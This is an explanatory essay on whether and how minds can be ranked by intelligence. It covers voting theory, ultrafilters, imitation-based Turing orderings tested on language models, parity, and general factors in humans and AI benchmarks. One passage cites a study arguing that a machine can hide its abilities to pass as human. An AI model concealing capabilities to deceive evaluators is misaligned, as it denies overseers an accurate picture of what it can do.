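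Majority voting can also work when the criteria disagree in an orderly way. Sometimes we can arrange the candidates in a line so that each voter has one favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle in this case. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from questions about human ageing. The newer of two versions of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 was the briefest and came second on both other criteria. With the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, all three criteria fit Black's condition, and majority voting ranks it first.

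The other way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use the scores themselves. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's. A weighted total of each mind's scores uses more information than rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Legg-Hutter intelligence avoids the theorem in the same way, since it adds up rewards. But anyone who adds scores has to decide how many points for proving theorems make up for a lost point for finding a way home, which is the choice we hoped to avoid.

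### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many computable environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses this to compare deterministic versions of Legg and Hutter's agents in deterministic environments. Each environment in an infinite list votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, and the vote counts the same whether the margin is 10,000 or 0.00001.

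To decide the election, we need to know which groups of environments are large or important enough to win. An ultrafilter is a complete list of winning groups that follows four rules:

- The empty group does not win.
- If a group wins, any larger group that contains it wins too.
- If two groups win, the environments they have in common also form a winning group.
- For any group, either it wins or the group of all the other environments does.

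Agent A is more intelligent than agent B, according to a given ultrafilter, if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning group. They are equally intelligent if the environments in which they tie form a winning group. Exactly one of the three groups (A ahead, B ahead or tied) is a winning group, so every pair of agents has a definite ranking.

The third rule prevents cycles. If A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two groups share, and by the third rule those shared environments are also a winning group. Majorities don't follow this rule. In the table of E, F and G, E beats F on theorems and faces, and F beats G on theorems and finding a way home. These two majorities share only theorems, and one task out of three is not a majority.

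One kind of ultrafilter counts a group as winning if it contains one particular environment, which makes that environment a dictator. Alexander shows that this would be a poor measure of intelligence because, for any agent and any one environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by ignoring everything it observes and playing the first agent's moves from memory.

Logicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist when infinitely many environments vote, because we can keep splitting a winning group forever without reaching a single environment. They have also proved that nobody can give an explicit example of such an ultrafilter. Alexander says this partly vindicates scholars who think that nobody can define intelligence.

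Nobody can use a ranking based on an ultrafilter without a dictator, because no finite group of environments can decide it. If one could, we could keep splitting the group and keeping the part that decides, until a single environment was left as dictator. A could therefore beat B in each of the first billion environments on the list and still rank below B, so no test we could finish would be evidence either way. Legg and Hutter's score has nearly the opposite problem. Alexander points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 digits, but these environments have almost no effect on the score.

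The ranking also depends on which ultrafilter we choose. Suppose A wins in every even-numbered environment and B wins in every odd-numbered one. Under some ultrafilters the even-numbered environments form a winning group, and under others the odd-numbered ones do, so either agent can rank first. The same is true whenever each agent beats the other in infinitely many environments. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters may rank agents differently, and suggests that they might measure different types of intelligence. The method meets Arrow's conditions, but we now have to choose an ultrafilter instead of weights.

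Another odd feature of Alexander's ranking is that a mind can rank equal to one that it dominates, though never below it. Suppose A always beats B in environments that begin with an even-numbered observation, and B always beats A in the others. A team that looks at the first observation and then lets the better member play dominates both A and B. But Alexander proves that the team is exactly as intelligent as whichever member does better in the winning group.

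### Playing safe

Alexander also found that the ranking of two agents can depend on our attitude to risk. For any agent, we can define a second one, the quitter, that acts the same way until it has earned a total reward of 1 and then does nothing. If doing nothing always earns 0 and rewards are never negative, the original agent always does at least as well as the quitter, because continuing can't lower its total.

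If environments can punish, carrying on is risky. The original agent might finish with 5 in one environment, but in another it might reach 1 and then lose 3, finishing with −2. The quitter finishes with 1 in both. The original agent ranks higher if we average the two results (1.5 to 1), but the quitter ranks higher if we care most about the worst result (1 to −2). Both rankings use the same tasks and results, and the judges may even agree that the two environments matter equally. Alexander concludes that if environments can punish, the relative intelligence of two agents ought to depend on how averse to risk we are.

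### Ranking by imitation

All these methods start from a list of tasks. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) proposes a ranking that doesn't need one. The ranking generalises Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human.

To compare A with B, a copy of B acts as the judge. It has an equal chance of talking to another copy of B or to A, which is instructed to imitate B, and then guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B if the judge is right no more than half the time, plus a small margin fixed in advance. A ranks strictly above B if A can pass for B but B cannot pass for A. Mitropolsky calls this a Turing ordering. He reasons that if B can't tell A from itself, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can judge.

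If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may still be unable to imitate C, because A has only shown that it can fool B, and C might ask different questions. Mitropolsky proves that A can also imitate C when three conditions hold: the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself during the test, judges sometimes ask their conversation partner to imitate a third agent, and an agent told to imitate C behaves the same way whatever came before that instruction.

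The proof starts with B as the judge. B will sometimes ask A to imitate C, and A must do this just as B would, or B would notice the difference. A's imitation must also look the same to C as B's does. If C could tell the two apart, B could catch A by asking a fresh copy of itself to play C, showing it the conversation, and checking its reaction. Since C can't tell B's imitation from a real C, it can't tell A's from one either. Mitropolsky admits that the proof assumes agents do the useful things they could do.

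He also writes that "any two agents are always comparable", which would mean that his ordering sorts all agents into layers from least to most intelligent where the conditions hold. Comparability doesn't follow from the definition, because two agents may each fail to imitate the other. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks for a password known only to its own copies. If two such agents have different passwords, each always detects that the other isn't a copy, so neither ranks at least as high as the other.

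Passwords have nothing to do with intelligence, and Mitropolsky and colleagues offer a variant in which the imitator can question a copy of its target beforehand to learn the password. But a missing skill can also expose an imitator. Mind A could ask for a hard proof, and mind B could ask for a route home through unfamiliar streets. If each can recognise a good answer to its own question, each will detect the other's imitation, and a short conversation beforehand won't teach either of them the missing skill. The paper now claims only a partial order, and only where the relation is transitive, meaning that A ranks at least as high as C whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B as C.

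The paper also reports the experiments that Mitropolsky had promised in March, in which he and his colleagues ran 2,160 conversations between nine language models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude caught it in 22 of 40 conversations and recognised its own copies in 39 of 40. When the roles were reversed, Gemini caught Claude in 23 of 40 and recognised its own copies in 38 of 40. Both judges were right about 76% of the time. Neither model ranks at least as high as the other unless we allow a margin of more than 26 percentage points. With no margin, the relation was transitive in just under 60% of cases.

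The experiments also raise doubts about what the ordering measures. In 88.5% of the conversations that Mitropolsky and colleagues analysed, the judge asked at least one question about identity or style. When they told judges to ignore such cues, Claude caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 conversations, while Gemini still caught Claude in 9 of 25. Each judge still recognised nearly all its own copies. Overall, Claude was right 52% of the time and Gemini 66%, so with a margin of 5 points Gemini would rank above Claude. The samples are small, but they suggest that the two models had been incomparable largely because of how they talk.

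A poor judge also makes its rivals look good. GPT-5.4 nearly always decided that it was talking to a different model, and wrongly rejected 32 of 39 copies of itself. It caught Gemini imitating it in 36 of 38 conversations, but counting both kinds of conversation, it was right only 56% of the time. An agent that was brilliant at mathematics but always answered "different" would be right exactly half the time, and by definition every other agent would rank at least as high.

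The opposite error is also possible, because a better mind may fail to pass for a worse one. *Capability Inversion*, a study of how to design tests that tell humans from machines, argues that a machine can hide its abilities but may misjudge how much to hide. If it overestimates what people can do, it reveals that it is a machine by performing "suspiciously well". A mind that dominated B on every ordinary task could therefore fail to rank above B.

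Some evidence still suggests that imitation is related to ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues gave each model a score that averaged how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and the small model Ministral 8B came last, and the order in between was close to that of standard leaderboards. The researchers add that this doesn't prove the test measures general intelligence. Like a chess rating, the score also depends on the pool of competitors.

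*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tested the connection by training a small model only to be mistaken for a stronger one. The small model never saw the right answers, but its accuracy on new questions rose by 13.0 percentage points in mathematics, 12.4 in common-sense reasoning, 11.9 in writing database queries and 5.4 in programming. The stronger model was more likely to identify an answer as its own if the answer was correct, so the small model became more accurate as it learned to pass for the stronger one. All four tests had answers that the researchers could check, so the result is weaker evidence about conversations in which the judge mostly listens for a familiar style.

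### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose we ask which of A and B is more intelligent overall, without choosing a weighting. In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues against the view that they must be about equal. Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems to have been more creative overall.

If Mozart and Michelangelo were exactly equal in creativity, any improvement to one would break the tie. A Mozart who had written one more good sonata would be slightly more creative than the real Mozart, so he would also have to be more creative than Michelangelo. But most people would find that comparison just as hard as the original one. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo were not equal. This small-improvement argument also applies to minds. If mind A gets slightly better at theorems,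 few people who hesitated to rank it against mind B will stop hesitating.

Chang has a second argument that we can compare such pairs. Chang imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart was obviously more creative, then improves him by tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. We can compare Mozart with the bad sculptor, and it seems that one tiny improvement could never make that comparison impossible. So we must be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo as well. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must stand in some fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

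John Broome had defended a different view in the 1990s, that such comparisons are merely vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and "more creative than Mozart" may have no exact boundary either. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, illustrates the dispute with an arrangement of Broome's, a line of sculptors ordered by creativity, from clearly less creative than Mozart to clearly more creative. Chang holds that some of the sculptors in between are on a par with Mozart, while Broome holds that it is indeterminate whether they are more creative than he is.

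Broome argued that the middle can't contain a definite fourth relation with blurred edges. Mozart is definitely not more creative than a sculptor near the upper edge, but it is unclear whether the sculptor is more creative than Mozart. Broome thought this imbalance would be enough to make the sculptor more creative than Mozart, so the edge would not be blurred. The middle must therefore either have sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or be vague throughout. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle that this kind of imbalance is enough to rank one thing above another.

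The argument from tiny steps is also suspect because it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a single grain would be a heap. Elson asks whether Chang's chain of sculptors has the same problem. If "we can compare them" is vague, a series of harmless-looking steps could lead from a true claim to a false one.

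Vagueness could explain the small-improvement argument. Suppose "more intelligent" is vague, so that any weight on theorems from 0.4 to 0.7 is acceptable. A leads B for weights above 0.56 and trails for weights below it, so neither definitely leads. If A's score for theorems rises from 9 to 9.5, the dividing line moves only to about 0.53, which still leaves acceptable weights on both sides. The comparison remains unsettled after the improvement, even though under each weighting one mind is better or they are equal.

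Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument is, on its own, consistent with vagueness, but she replies that borderline cases of vague words and hard comparisons feel different once we try to settle them. Stipulating that a man with fewer than 5,000 hairs is bald leaves nothing to argue about, whereas if we stipulate that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, we still want to know how they really compare. It is less clear that such a question remains for minds A and B, because once we know both their scores and have fixed a weight for each task, it is hard to say what else there is to ask about their intelligence. This favours Broome, at least if intelligence is nothing more than success at tasks. Anyone who thinks intelligence is something further, which the tasks only indicate, has more reason to side with Chang.

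### Rankings that hold whatever the weighting

Some comparisons avoid this problem. Mind C, with scores of 4 and 2, is worse than A at both tasks, so A leads C under every weighting. Mind D, with 9 and 8, matches A on theorems and is better at finding a way home. D therefore leads A unless finding a way home has zero weight, in which case they tie.

Even when neither mind dominates the other, one can still rank higher under every weighting that anyone seriously defends. A's lead over B is 9 times the weight on theorems, minus 5. If all the judges put that weight between 0.6 and 0.9, A's lead is between 0.4 and 3.1, so they can agree that A ranks higher without agreeing on the weight. We need to check only the two ends of the range, because the lead rises steadily with the weight.

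We can sometimes rule out a mind as the best even though no other mind dominates it. Suppose M scores 6 for theorems and 5 for finding a way home. A is worse than M at finding a way home and B is worse at theorems, so neither dominates M. But M's weighted average is never more than 6, and under every weighting either A or B scores at least 6.3, so M can beat one of them but never both. Unlike dominance, this result depends on the scale used for scoring. If a new marking scheme for theorems kept the minds in the same order but raised M's 6 to 8.9, M would come first under equal weights, by about 7 to B's 6.5.

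How often one mind dominates another depends on the list of tasks. Adding a task can remove dominance. For example, C would no longer rank below A if the list included recognising faces and C turned out to be better at it. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments.

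## Does one general ability lie behind success at many tasks?

If a single ability determined how well minds do at everything, a mind with more of it would do better at every task, and ranking minds would be easy. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, that intelligence instead has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".

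### The squirrel and the centre fielder

Kelly objects that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses higher up, and machines about to surpass us all. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder. Bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have, so he prefers a diagram that puts every living species on the rim of a circle. He also doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a horse, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, though much of the rest of its mind is weaker than ours.

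The circle is weak evidence, because cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved and cheetahs are still faster. The squirrel is better evidence, since it beats us at something that seems to be part of intelligence.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied with a comparison to baseball in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better at it than Felten because they beat him at each of these skills. Felten has no firm view on whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but he argues that even if it has many, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being ahead on all of them.

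This relation is called dominance. Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because the squirrel example shows only that humans don't dominate squirrels on a list of tasks that includes finding acorns. It doesn't rule out a mind that remembers where acorns are better than a squirrel and does everything else better than a human.

Kelly also argues that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse than a specialist at each. But a trade-off only limits what a mind can do with given resources. Suppose one mind has 10 units of effort to divide between two skills, and another has 30. The first can't get above 10 at either skill, while the second can reach 15 at both. Trade-offs therefore don't rule out a mind that is better than us at everything, though they might rule out one that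 is the best of all minds at everything, because a specialist with equal resources could beat it at any one task.

One reader of Felten's post raised a stronger objection. We know what skills a centre fielder needs, but we have no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence, so we can't be sure that a mind is ahead on all of them.

Kelly could also make the weaker claim that dominance is possible but rare. If ten abilities were unrelated, comparing two minds would be like tossing ten coins, and one mind would beat the other at all ten only once in 512 comparisons. How rare dominance is depends on whether minds that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which psychologists have studied in humans for over a century.

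### How psychologists extract a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists measure such tendencies with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise exactly in step. These invented figures show the pattern that Spearman found:

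| Test | Arithmetic | Mazes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mazes | | | 0.30 |

Spearman supposed that each score mixes a general factor, *g*, with something specific to that test. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If we multiply vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and mazes, then divide by the correlation between those two, we get the square of vocabulary's loading. This is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

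With four tests, we can also check the theory. If *g* is all that the tests share, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations must give the same product for every split. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Real data fit less neatly, so psychologists usually add broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between *g* and the individual tests.

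The square of a loading is the share of the variance (the spread of people's scores) that *g* accounts for on that test. In the example, it ranges from 25% for memory to 64% for vocabulary. Many researchers now use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the findings in humans. The first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

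This method takes the weights from the correlations, so no judge has to choose them. But it may not solve the problem of weighting, because a test gets a high weight for agreeing with the other tests, even if it is unimportant. If we added five more memory tests to the table, the first component would shift towards memory.

Even when the general factor is strong, in most pairs of people neither person is better at everything. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variance, which is well within the range found in humans. But if the scores follow bell curves and two people are chosen at random, one will beat the other on all ten tests only 2 times in 11. In the other 9 cases, each person will beat the other on at least one test.

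### Is *g* a cause or a summary?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, who defended *g* for decades, thought it might be the speed or efficiency of the brain. Other researchers have identified it with a network in the parietal and frontal lobes.

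Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests could all be positively correlated without a general ability behind them. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and each test draws on 50 of them at random, then any two tests will share about 25 elements and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, the mutualism model, in which abilities help each other grow. A child who reads more learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simplified version, each ability ends up at the child's own limit for it plus half the level of the other ability. If a child's limits are 3 for reading and 3 for vocabulary, both abilities reach 6. If another child has limits of 6 and 3, reading reaches 10 and vocabulary reaches 8, even though the two children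 have the same limit for vocabulary. Even if the two limits are unrelated across children, the final abilities will correlate at 0.8.

The effects of training might show which explanation is right. We can't tell from the correlations alone, since all the explanations predict them. If mutualism is correct, teaching a child to read better should also improve other abilities as the child develops. On Thomson's account, it should help only with tests that share the trained elements. If *g* is a separate cause, practising one test should not change *g*.

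The answer matters for ranking minds. If *g* is a cause, one person can have more of it than another even when each scores higher on some tests, which would favour Chang's view of hard comparisons over Broome's. If *g* is only a summary, then once we know two people's scores and how much each test counts, there is no further fact about who has more *g*, just as there is no further fact about whether the cost of living has risen once we know how every price has changed and how much each one counts.

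### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner's theory is that people have several distinct intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical and bodily-kinesthetic intelligence (skill in using one's body). In *Are Some Intelligences Superior to Others?*, he answers a student's question by saying that none is superior to the rest. In the nineteenth century, Harvard required applicants to know ancient languages, whereas selective colleges now care more about mathematics. If computers become much better than us at mathematics, he suggests, we may come to prize bodily skill or self-knowledge instead.

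The example of Harvard shows that people weight abilities differently at different times, but not whether the abilities correlate. Gardner also writes that "any teacher knows" that excellence in one intelligence doesn't predict excellence in another. Critics reply that he has never tested this properly, and he admits that some of his intelligences still lack validated tests. In 2006 the psychologists Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences that Gardner then listed. Most of the tests of the more purely cognitive intelligences, such as language, logic and spatial reasoning, correlated substantially with a general factor, while the tests of movement and music correlated with it more weakly.

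Teachers could easily miss a correlation of this size. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, a third of the pupils who are above average at one are below average at the other. So a teacher would meet many good writers who struggle with algebra, even though good writers are more likely than other pupils to be good at it. Gardner also accepts that some general capacities, such as attention, may cut across his intelligences.

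### From people to other minds

Spearman's method describes how people differ, so it leaves out whatever they all share. If everyone scored full marks on a test of recognising a cup from an unfamiliar angle, the test would have no correlation with any other and would get no weight. But a machine might fail it completely, which would be a large difference between the machine and us.

The correlations may also not hold outside the group in which we found them. Among people, skill at arithmetic predicts vocabulary fairly well, but a pocket calculator is faultless at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. It would therefore be a mistake to give the calculator a *g* score based on its arithmetic.

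Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, but finding a general factor within each species doesn't put mice and humans on the same scale. The two factors could have different causes and give weight to different tasks. To put both species on one scale, we would need evidence of how each does on common tasks, and it is difficult to compare species fairly.

### General factors in AI models

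Researchers can apply the same methods to language models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as mental tests. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a similar analysis of widely used benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied scores from a public leaderboard. Krakauer compiled his data mostly from developers' own reports.

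| Analysis | Data | First factor or component | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023; models with at least 8 scores | About half the variance | A second component of borderline significance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of the variance | No second factor retained |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of the variance | No significant second component |
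| Kearns | 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks | 72% of the variance that five factors explain together | Four smaller factors |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's figure, for instance, is a share of the variance his factors explain, not of the total variance. But all four analyses found one large factor, and the disagreement is mainly about what else there is. *ADELE technical blog* notes that an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another study found only one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) falls between these, with a single general factor and some remaining links between tests with related content, such as two that both include mathematics.

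Models scored high on Epoch AI's second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Benchmarks with scores for both GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, will therefore correlate with each other.

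Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark were rising and compared each model's scores with what its release date predicted. The first component still explained 77% of the variance. Models that scored higher than predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too.

Model size may also explain part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters in each model (the values adjusted during training), the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. His description of the dominant factor as a proxy for size seems too strong, because size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is similar to those between human mental tests.

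Krakauer also thinks the general factor has begun to weaken. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specialising, but with only seven models in each group, it could easily be chance. He also removed the first component, found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that improving one ability comes at the expense of another. If that were right, it would support Kelly on trade-offs. But removing the first component is much like comparing each model's scores with its own average, and no model can be above its own average on everything. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

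One factor may account for so much partly because language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them. Similarly, pupils at a school that can afford good teachers in every subject might do well in both French and chemistry, even if learning French didn't help them with chemistry.

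Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they came from one general ability or from developers training models in many separate skills. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that explanation. A better test would be whether the general factor still predicted success at an unusual task that no developer had trained for. Such a test is difficult to run because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. The results so far therefore establish a psychometric *g* for language models but don't show that a psychological one lies behind it.

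The general factor can be used to compare models, whatever its cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines scores from many benchmarks into one figure for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

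The index ranks every model against every other, but its units are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added people to the scale and found that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models. A single scale gives each benchmark only one difficulty, so the author tested a version with four dimensions. The single factor works best within the population it was derived from, as the calculator example would lead us to expect.

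### Is human intelligence general?

Kelly also claimed that humans don't have general-purpose minds. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument about this between two well-known AI researchers in December 2025. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that we only think of ourselves as general. For example, he said we are bad at chess compared with computers because we can't remember and search through enough possible moves.

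Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that a general system is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable" given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

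In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three co-authors argue the opposing case. They accuse their opponents of defining generality by what humans can do and then praising humans for being general. Evolution made us good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and we don't notice the tasks we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays poorly compared with a chess program. Whatever a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, real brains have neither and can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems.

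Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet if it means being able to carry out any computer program, and impossible to meet if it means being able to learn any computable pattern. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, but a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, so this ability doesn't make human minds special. Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so if the brain works like a computer, there are computable patterns it would never learn from experience.

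The standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply is no more useful, because any finite mind can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Most of those problems, like most infinite sequences, have no pattern to find. Generality makes more sense as a matter of degree, where one mind is more general than another if it can do or learn a wider range of tasks from a stated list. By this measure, Carlsen is more general than a chess program that always beats him, though each is better than the other at some tasks.

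Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They appeal to the no free lunch theorem, and add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks to learn can give almost no energy to each. The energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share, but skills overlap. Learning to read, for example, helps a person learn both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues say that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program that became far better than earlier methods at predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that task. They doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it had specialised parts.

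That exception is a large concession, because a system that sends each task to the right specialised part is still one system, and it could be better than a human at every task on a list. Whether anyone has built such a system is a separate question. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, Hassabis himself called current models "jagged intelligences" in February 2026 because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

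Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with how fast a system learns useful new skills. They leave open how to decide which skills are useful. If each of two systems learns some skills faster than the other, we still need to weight the skills to say which learns faster overall.

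## How can very different minds be compared fairly?

Every method of ranking minds by what they do relies on test results. A low score may mean that a mind lacks an ability, or only that the test did not suit it. Gibbons once seemed less intelligent than other apes because they did badly on tests that required picking up strings from a flat surface. Their long, hooked fingers, suited to swinging through trees, are clumsy at this. When the primatologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height in the 1960s, his gibbons did about as well as other apes.

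### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" is grammatical English, but most English speakers lose track of who did what. With a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse ran away. They know the grammar but have trouble keeping track of the sentence in memory. Psychologists now apply the distinction to all kinds of abilities.

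Success on a test can mislead too. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

The British psychologist Euan Macphail took the worry about unsuitable tests especially far. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he reviewed decades of experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He proposed keeping a null hypothesis until the evidence refuted it: non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all. He made an exception for humans because of language. He argued that whenever one species did worse than another, the cause could be a difference in eyesight, movement or hunger.

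One of the tests he discussed rewards an animal for choosing the left of two keys, then the right, then the left again, and so on. Rats make fewer mistakes with each switch. Early experiments found no such improvement in fish, which suggested that fish can't learn how to learn. But later experiments with different training conditions found it in goldfish.

Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because a fish that fails under ten sets of conditions might succeed under an eleventh. But a pattern across many tests can count against it. In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined results from many kinds of experiment on primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better throughout. Poor eyesight or weak motivation might explain one bad result, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the flaws of so many tests all favoured the same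 animals.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in 2013 that we also misjudge the human side of the comparison. He called this "anthropofabulation", which combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, or making up flattering stories about ourselves. For example, a chimpanzee may avoid food that a dominant rival can see. Sceptics say it might only be reacting to the direction of the rival's head and eyes, without understanding what the rival sees. But people also rely on such cues much of the time, usually without conscious reasoning. If using them shows that a chimpanzee doesn't understand what others see, it should show the same about us. Buckner later made the same complaint about critics of artificial neural networks, who treat a network's odd errors as proof that it understands nothing but dismiss similar human errors as lapses.

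### Apes and toddlers

Esther Herrmann and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of apes and children in 2007. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all living in sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests involved physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount. Others involved social ones, such as copying a solution or using a pointing gesture to find something.

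| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, but are not generally more intelligent than apes. Critics, including the primatologists Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal, objected that the children and apes took the social tests under different conditions. Humans tested both groups, so only the apes had to learn from and communicate with a member of another species. The children also had a parent with them.

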